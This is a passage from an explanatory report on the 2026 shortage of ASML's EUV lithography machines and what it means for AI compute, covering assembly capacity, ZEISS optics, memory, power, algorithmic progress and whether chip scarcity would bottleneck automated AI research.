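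Accuracy is the best explanation for the difficulty with the mirrors in particular. The Shenzhen team reportedly had money, former ASML staff and a design that it knew would work, and it still fell short on optics. This account comes from unnamed sources, but the report of ZEISS lenses in Yuliangsheng's machine also suggests that optics are the obstacle. More money would not quickly close the gap, because even ZEISS needs about a year to make each High-NA mirror. A newcomer can polish many mirrors at once, but has to wait until the first ones are finished to learn what went wrong.

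## The shortage of EUV machines in 2026 and what it means for AI

In 2026 chip makers wanted more EUV machines than ASML could build, mainly because of demand for artificial intelligence (AI) chips. An AI model needs a huge number of calculations during training, when it learns from data, and more every time someone uses it. Large processors do most of these calculations, and making their finest layers requires EUV light. A shortage of EUV machines could therefore limit the computing power available for AI a year or two later, unless another shortage limits it first or better software makes up the difference.

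### April to November 2026

In April Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). But in June, according to Vels' *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* (2026), he told a conference in Antwerp that "there is a bottleneck", because nobody had ever built capacity on this scale at this speed. He said that the chip industry used to grow by about 7 per cent a year and that AI alone was now pushing growth above 20 per cent.

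In its third-quarter results on 14 October, ASML (2026) warned that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand" of its customers. Some already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is not yet taking those orders because it does not want to sell everything to the first few customers and have none left for others.

ASML benefits when investors think demand is strong, so its warning deserves some caution. But its customers also have money at stake in their forecasts, because ASML now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels.

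Investors have become more doubtful since then. ASML's American shares fell from about $1,715 on the day of the warning to $1,266 on 20 November. *ASML Aktienanalyse* (2026), a German investor page, links the fall to doubts about AI spending but finds no clear trigger for that day's drop. ASML expects to publish its first sales forecast for 2027 on 27 January.

### How many machines ASML can build

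ASML's ordinary EUV machines, which it calls "low NA", cost about $200 million each, and its High-NA machines cost about $400 million. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter and that customers wait more than a year for delivery after ordering.

In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65 low-NA machines. It planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was studying another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. By October it was considering adding perhaps a dozen more.

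| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 43 | delivered |
| 2022 | 55 | target |
| 2025 | 45 to 50 | estimate |
| 2026 | about 65 | company forecast |
| 2027 | about 85 | company plan |
| 2028 | about 110, perhaps 122 | under study |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Dutch technology site Tweakers. The estimate for 2025 is based on ASML's forecast that its EUV revenue will grow by over 45 per cent in 2026. If prices stayed the same, that would mean about 45 machines in 2025. Newer models cost more, so the real number was probably a little higher.

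Even the output planned for 2028 is only about 70 per cent above that of 2026. Fouquet said in Antwerp that demand in some important parts of the market would at least double within a few years.

ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but the first phase will not be ready until 2029. ASML therefore has to build the extra machines for 2027 and 2028 in its existing buildings. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's July call with analysts, confirms that the planned increases need no new clean rooms, the dust-free halls where workers assemble the machines.

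A factory's output depends on its space and on how long each machine occupies it:

machines per year = machines under assembly at once ÷ years to assemble each one.

If the halls can hold only as many unfinished machines as they do now, ASML has to cut the assembly time by 23 per cent to go from 65 machines a year to 85. Reaching 110 would take a cut of 41 per cent, and reaching 122 a cut of 47 per cent. ASML is trying to shorten the assembly time, but each further cut is harder because workers still have to align and test every machine before it leaves. If ASML rearranged the halls to fit more machines, it would not have to cut the time as much.

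### The warning of 2022

ASML had predicted a shortage before. In March 2022 Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, told the Financial Times that chip makers would be short of machines for at least two years. He said ASML had to raise its capacity by well over 50 per cent.

That expansion did not come for several years. ASML probably built fewer EUV machines in 2025 than the 55 it had aimed for in 2022. Its output for 2026 is about 50 per cent above that of 2021, so the increase took five years and is still smaller than the one Wennink had called for.

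The printing capacity that ASML adds each year has grown more than the number of machines, because newer machines are faster. The NXE:3600D, the newest model in 2021, could expose about 160 wafers an hour, and the NXE:3800E can expose 220. The capacity added each year has therefore at least doubled since 2021.

Weak demand probably explains much of the pause. In a video about the July results (ASML, 2026), Fouquet said the company had to "reaccelerate" its output of the older immersion machines, which implies that output had slowed. If ASML had expanded as much as Wennink wanted, some of its halls might have stood empty until 2025, but it would have been ready for the rush of 2026.

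Some investors are happy for ASML to be cautious about expanding production. NDTV Profit's *ASML Bottleneck* quotes Nick Rossolillo, who runs an investment service that owns ASML shares: "Staying capacity constrained protects the business". He expects orders to weaken in 2028 and 2029, after chip makers finish several new factories. ASML plans to raise its prices from 2027. As the only seller, it risks less by building too few machines than by building too many, although its customers would rather it built too many.

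### Accurate enough or fast enough

The Shenzhen team reportedly has not reached the accuracy needed to make a working machine it can sell. ASML has a working machine and a queue of customers who want more of the same model. Its problem resembles that of Boulton and Watt in 1778, when they had a good engine but refused new orders until the following year.

Accuracy can still slow production, because accurate parts take a long time to make. In 2022, Wennink gave the example of ZEISS, which had to get permits, build clean rooms, order equipment and hire people before it could supply more optics. It then needed more than twelve months to make them.

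ZEISS can work on many mirrors at once, but it cannot respond quickly to new demand. To supply an extra machine in 2028, it has to start the mirrors during 2027, in clean rooms that exist by then. This may help explain why ASML is talking about a dozen extra machines for 2028 rather than fifty.

Evidence conflicts on whether ZEISS now limits ASML's output. In July, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reported that ZEISS was expanding its German plants to relieve a "critical constraint" on that output. In October, Fouquet told investors that ASML's suppliers, including ZEISS, were not the limiting factor. Both could be right if ZEISS had already prepared for the 110 machines ASML was planning but would need to expand further for many more. Fouquet had a reason to reassure investors, but he also knows far more about the supply chain than outsiders do.

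If ZEISS is not the limit, ASML's own assembly halls probably are, and accuracy would then be a less direct cause of the shortage. Aligning mirrors and testing overlay presumably take up part of the assembly time, but ASML has not published how much.

ASML can afford to expand faster. At the end of September it had €12.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and during the quarter it spent €4.1 billion buying back its own shares, about as much as it spends on research and development in ten months. It could have started its new campus earlier if it had been sure of the demand.

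Demand has so far been lower for High-NA machines, the most accurate that ASML makes. ASML sold one in the second quarter. On the July call, an analyst brought up TSMC's remarks that High-NA was too expensive. Fouquet answered that it would become cheaper than repeated printing with low-NA machines once it was as mature as they are. Samsung plans to use High-NA in mass production by 2028 and TSMC by 2030.

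### What a shortfall does to chip output

Chip makers keep EUV machines for many years, so a shortfall in new machines has a smaller effect on the total they own. They probably had about 350 by the end of 2026. Adding 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would increase that number by about 56 per cent in two years, or 59 per cent with a dozen more machines.

Speeding up existing machines could therefore add more capacity than building extra ones. If upgrades made all 350 machines 10 per cent faster, the added capacity would equal that of 35 new machines, nearly three times the dozen that ASML is considering. Many upgrades are software, so they stop a machine only briefly. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose 19 per cent between the second and third quarters.

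Chip makers can also move machines from other products to AI. Suppose AI chips used a fifth of the world's EUV capacity in 2026 and half in 2028, while total capacity grew by 56 per cent. The capacity used for AI would then grow almost fourfold (0.5 × 1.56 ÷ 0.2 = 3.9). Buyers of phones and computers would face higher prices. This source of growth would eventually run out, because AI's share can't exceed 100 per cent.

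The shortage will also affect some chip makers more than others. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, said in July that it did not expect the supply of equipment to hold back its expansion. As ASML's largest customer, it may have ordered early enough. A newcomer such as Elon Musk's planned TeraFab would have to wait behind customers that ordered earlier.

### Memory, packaging, electricity and finance

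An AI processor is useless without memory to hold the model's data, a package that joins the two, and electricity to run them. The amount of working computing power that companies can add is roughly

the smallest of (processors, memory, packages, electricity),

with each measured by how many complete systems it could supply. More EUV machines would not help if one of the others is smaller.

Memory is probably the tightest of these in 2026. AI processors use stacks of fast memory chips called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, and Fouquet said in July that memory prices showed a "clear need for more supply". ASML expects its revenue to grow by 75 per cent from memory makers in 2026 and by 25 per cent from makers of advanced processors.

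Memory also depends partly on EUV, because memory makers are using it for more layers, often to replace several exposures on older machines. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore limit production of both processors and memory. Construction time is another limit. In 2022 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that a chip factory takes two years to build and receives its equipment in the third or fourth year. On that schedule, a memory maker that started a factory in 2026 could not have installed EUV machines in it that year, even if ASML had delivered them.

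A few years earlier, the limit was packaging. TSMC places processors and memory stacks side by side on a thin base with dense wiring. In September 2023 its then chairman, Mark Liu, said that a shortage of this packaging, rather than of the chips, was limiting the supply of AI processors. The wiring in such a package is far coarser than the lines EUV prints, so packaging firms can add capacity without waiting for ZEISS. Packaging still matters because, according to Fouquet, AI chips now improve mainly by joining several chips and stacking them.

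By a rough estimate, the AI chips that one EUV machine can print in a year would draw 1 to 2 gigawatts of electricity. If a machine exposes an average of 100 wafers an hour over the year, allowing for maintenance and for layers that need more light than the rated speed assumes, it makes about 876,000 exposures. If a wafer of AI processors needs 20 EUV exposures and yields 30 large working chips, that is enough for about 1.3 million chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of memory and cooling, they would draw about 2 gigawatts. If the memory needs as many EUV exposures as the processors, the figure falls to about 1 gigawatt per machine, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

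On that estimate, if a quarter of the 85 machines of 2027 printed chips for AI, the chips they printed in a year would need about 21 gigawatts of power. The true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. Even 7 gigawatts a year would be a lot of new power to connect, and the machines already installed would be printing AI chips too. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, listed the availability of power among the constraints that could hurt ASML.

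Financing problems would reduce the demand for chips rather than the supply. Chip stocks have fallen because investors worry that higher interest rates will make data centres harder to fund, and in October the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology firms reached a record. The EUV machines are a modest part of the cost. At $200 million each, 85 low-NA machines come to $17 billion, while TSMC alone plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. But if investors stopped paying for data centres, the shortage of ASML's machines could disappear within a year, as the 2022 shortage seems to have done.

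### AI in chip design and lithography

AI already helps with several steps of chip making. Vels reports that ASML uses it to predict how a new machine design will perform and to spot faults during manufacturing. At customers' factories, AI programs analyse production data and look for defects that older methods miss. ASML has also partnered with the French company Mistral AI to adjust thousands of machine settings continuously. Vels gives no figures for the gains.

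Better defect inspection could help make up for the shortage of EUV machines, because a machine takes as long to print a bad chip as a good one. If inspection raised the share of working chips from 50 to 55 per cent, a factory would get 10 per cent more working chips from the same exposures.

Computers also prepare the masks. Light spreads out as it passes through an optical system, so a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print rounded corners and lines of the wrong width. Engineers distort the mask pattern to correct for this, which requires calculations for billions of shapes. In 2023 Nvidia, which sells AI computer systems, claimed that 500 of them could do the mask calculations of 40,000 ordinary systems. Most of that gain came from faster hardware and rewritten software. Nvidia later added AI that proposes a nearly finished mask for the usual program to correct.

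The evidence on whether AI improves chip design is mixed. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to arrange the large blocks of a chip, and reports that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google used the program for its own AI processors. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the method in which older programs often did as well or better. Google's team replied that the tests had left out an important step, training the program on other chips first.

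Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to write many versions of a program, tests them and improves the best ones. It found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the change into a forthcoming processor. Such a design gets more calculations out of each exposure, but customers benefit only after a factory has printed the new chip.

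### Better software instead of more chips

Better software can increase what chips accomplish much faster than ASML can increase their supply. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, software alone would let the same chips do eight times as much after two years. Even at 14 months, the gain would be more than threefold, while the stock of EUV machines might grow by 56 per cent.

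This comparison favors software in one respect. Developers found the better methods while their supply of chips was growing quickly, and they used those methods to build larger models. Nobody has seen how fast software improves when the number of chips stays the same.

More efficient AI software may also increase the demand for chips. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that more economical steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. Cheaper AI attracts more users in the same way, so better software will not necessarily end the shortage of ASML's machines, though it does let a fixed number of chips support more capable models.

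*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could help improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and helping to produce more chips. Better software can run on existing chips straight away. A new chip design has to be made in a chip factory, and making more chips requires more factories and more machines. On this account, a shortage of EUV machines limits chip production most directly and software least.

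AI has already saved some computing power through better software. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. Both gains are small, and the first shows why a large improvement in one step often saves little overall.

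### Does AI research need more chips?

Researchers may struggle to keep improving AI software without many more chips, because their work depends heavily on experiments. They seldom know in advance whether a new training method will work, so they try it on a model and measure the result. If AI programs could do the work of thousands of researchers, they would produce far more ideas than the available chips could test.

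Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula for two inputs. Let C be the computing power for experiments and R the amount of research effort, with both equal to 1 at the start:

research output = (½C^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ).

ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If this elasticity is above 1, extra effort can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

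Suppose research effort grows a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same. Output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, but less than twofold if it is 0.5. In the second case, more effort alone could never raise output past twice its original level. Only more computing power would raise that ceiling, and doubling the chips would double it. If the elasticity is low, the number of EUV machines matters a great deal to AI research.

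Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of about 2.6, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their test relied on computing becoming much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

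Whitfill and Wu then assumed that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models of the day. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption the estimate fell to about zero, which means extra researchers could not replace experiments at all. Neither estimate is precise, because Whitfill and Wu draw on only four companies, much of whose spending is secret. The two results still show that the disagreement depends on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model.

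There are good arguments on each side. Researchers test most ideas on small models first, and they can often predict from several small runs how a larger one will behave. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. A thousand capable AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and catch mistakes before a run started.

However, some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones, and some faults appear only at full size. Making experiments more efficient helps less if researchers need to run each one on an ever larger model. Choosing experiments carefully also has a limit, because researchers still have to run the one that settles the question.

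A company could test this by giving two research groups the same number of chips but one group ten times as many AI researchers, then comparing how much each group's methods improved over several months. Past data can't easily settle the question because companies added researchers and chips together.

Even if AI research depends on chips, the shortage of EUV machines need not slow research as much as it slows the supply of chips. AI companies divide their chips among experiments, training and serving customers. When chips are scarce, a company can move some from customers to research, though it gives up revenue. A company that used a tenth of its chips for experiments could double its research computing by moving another tenth from other work.
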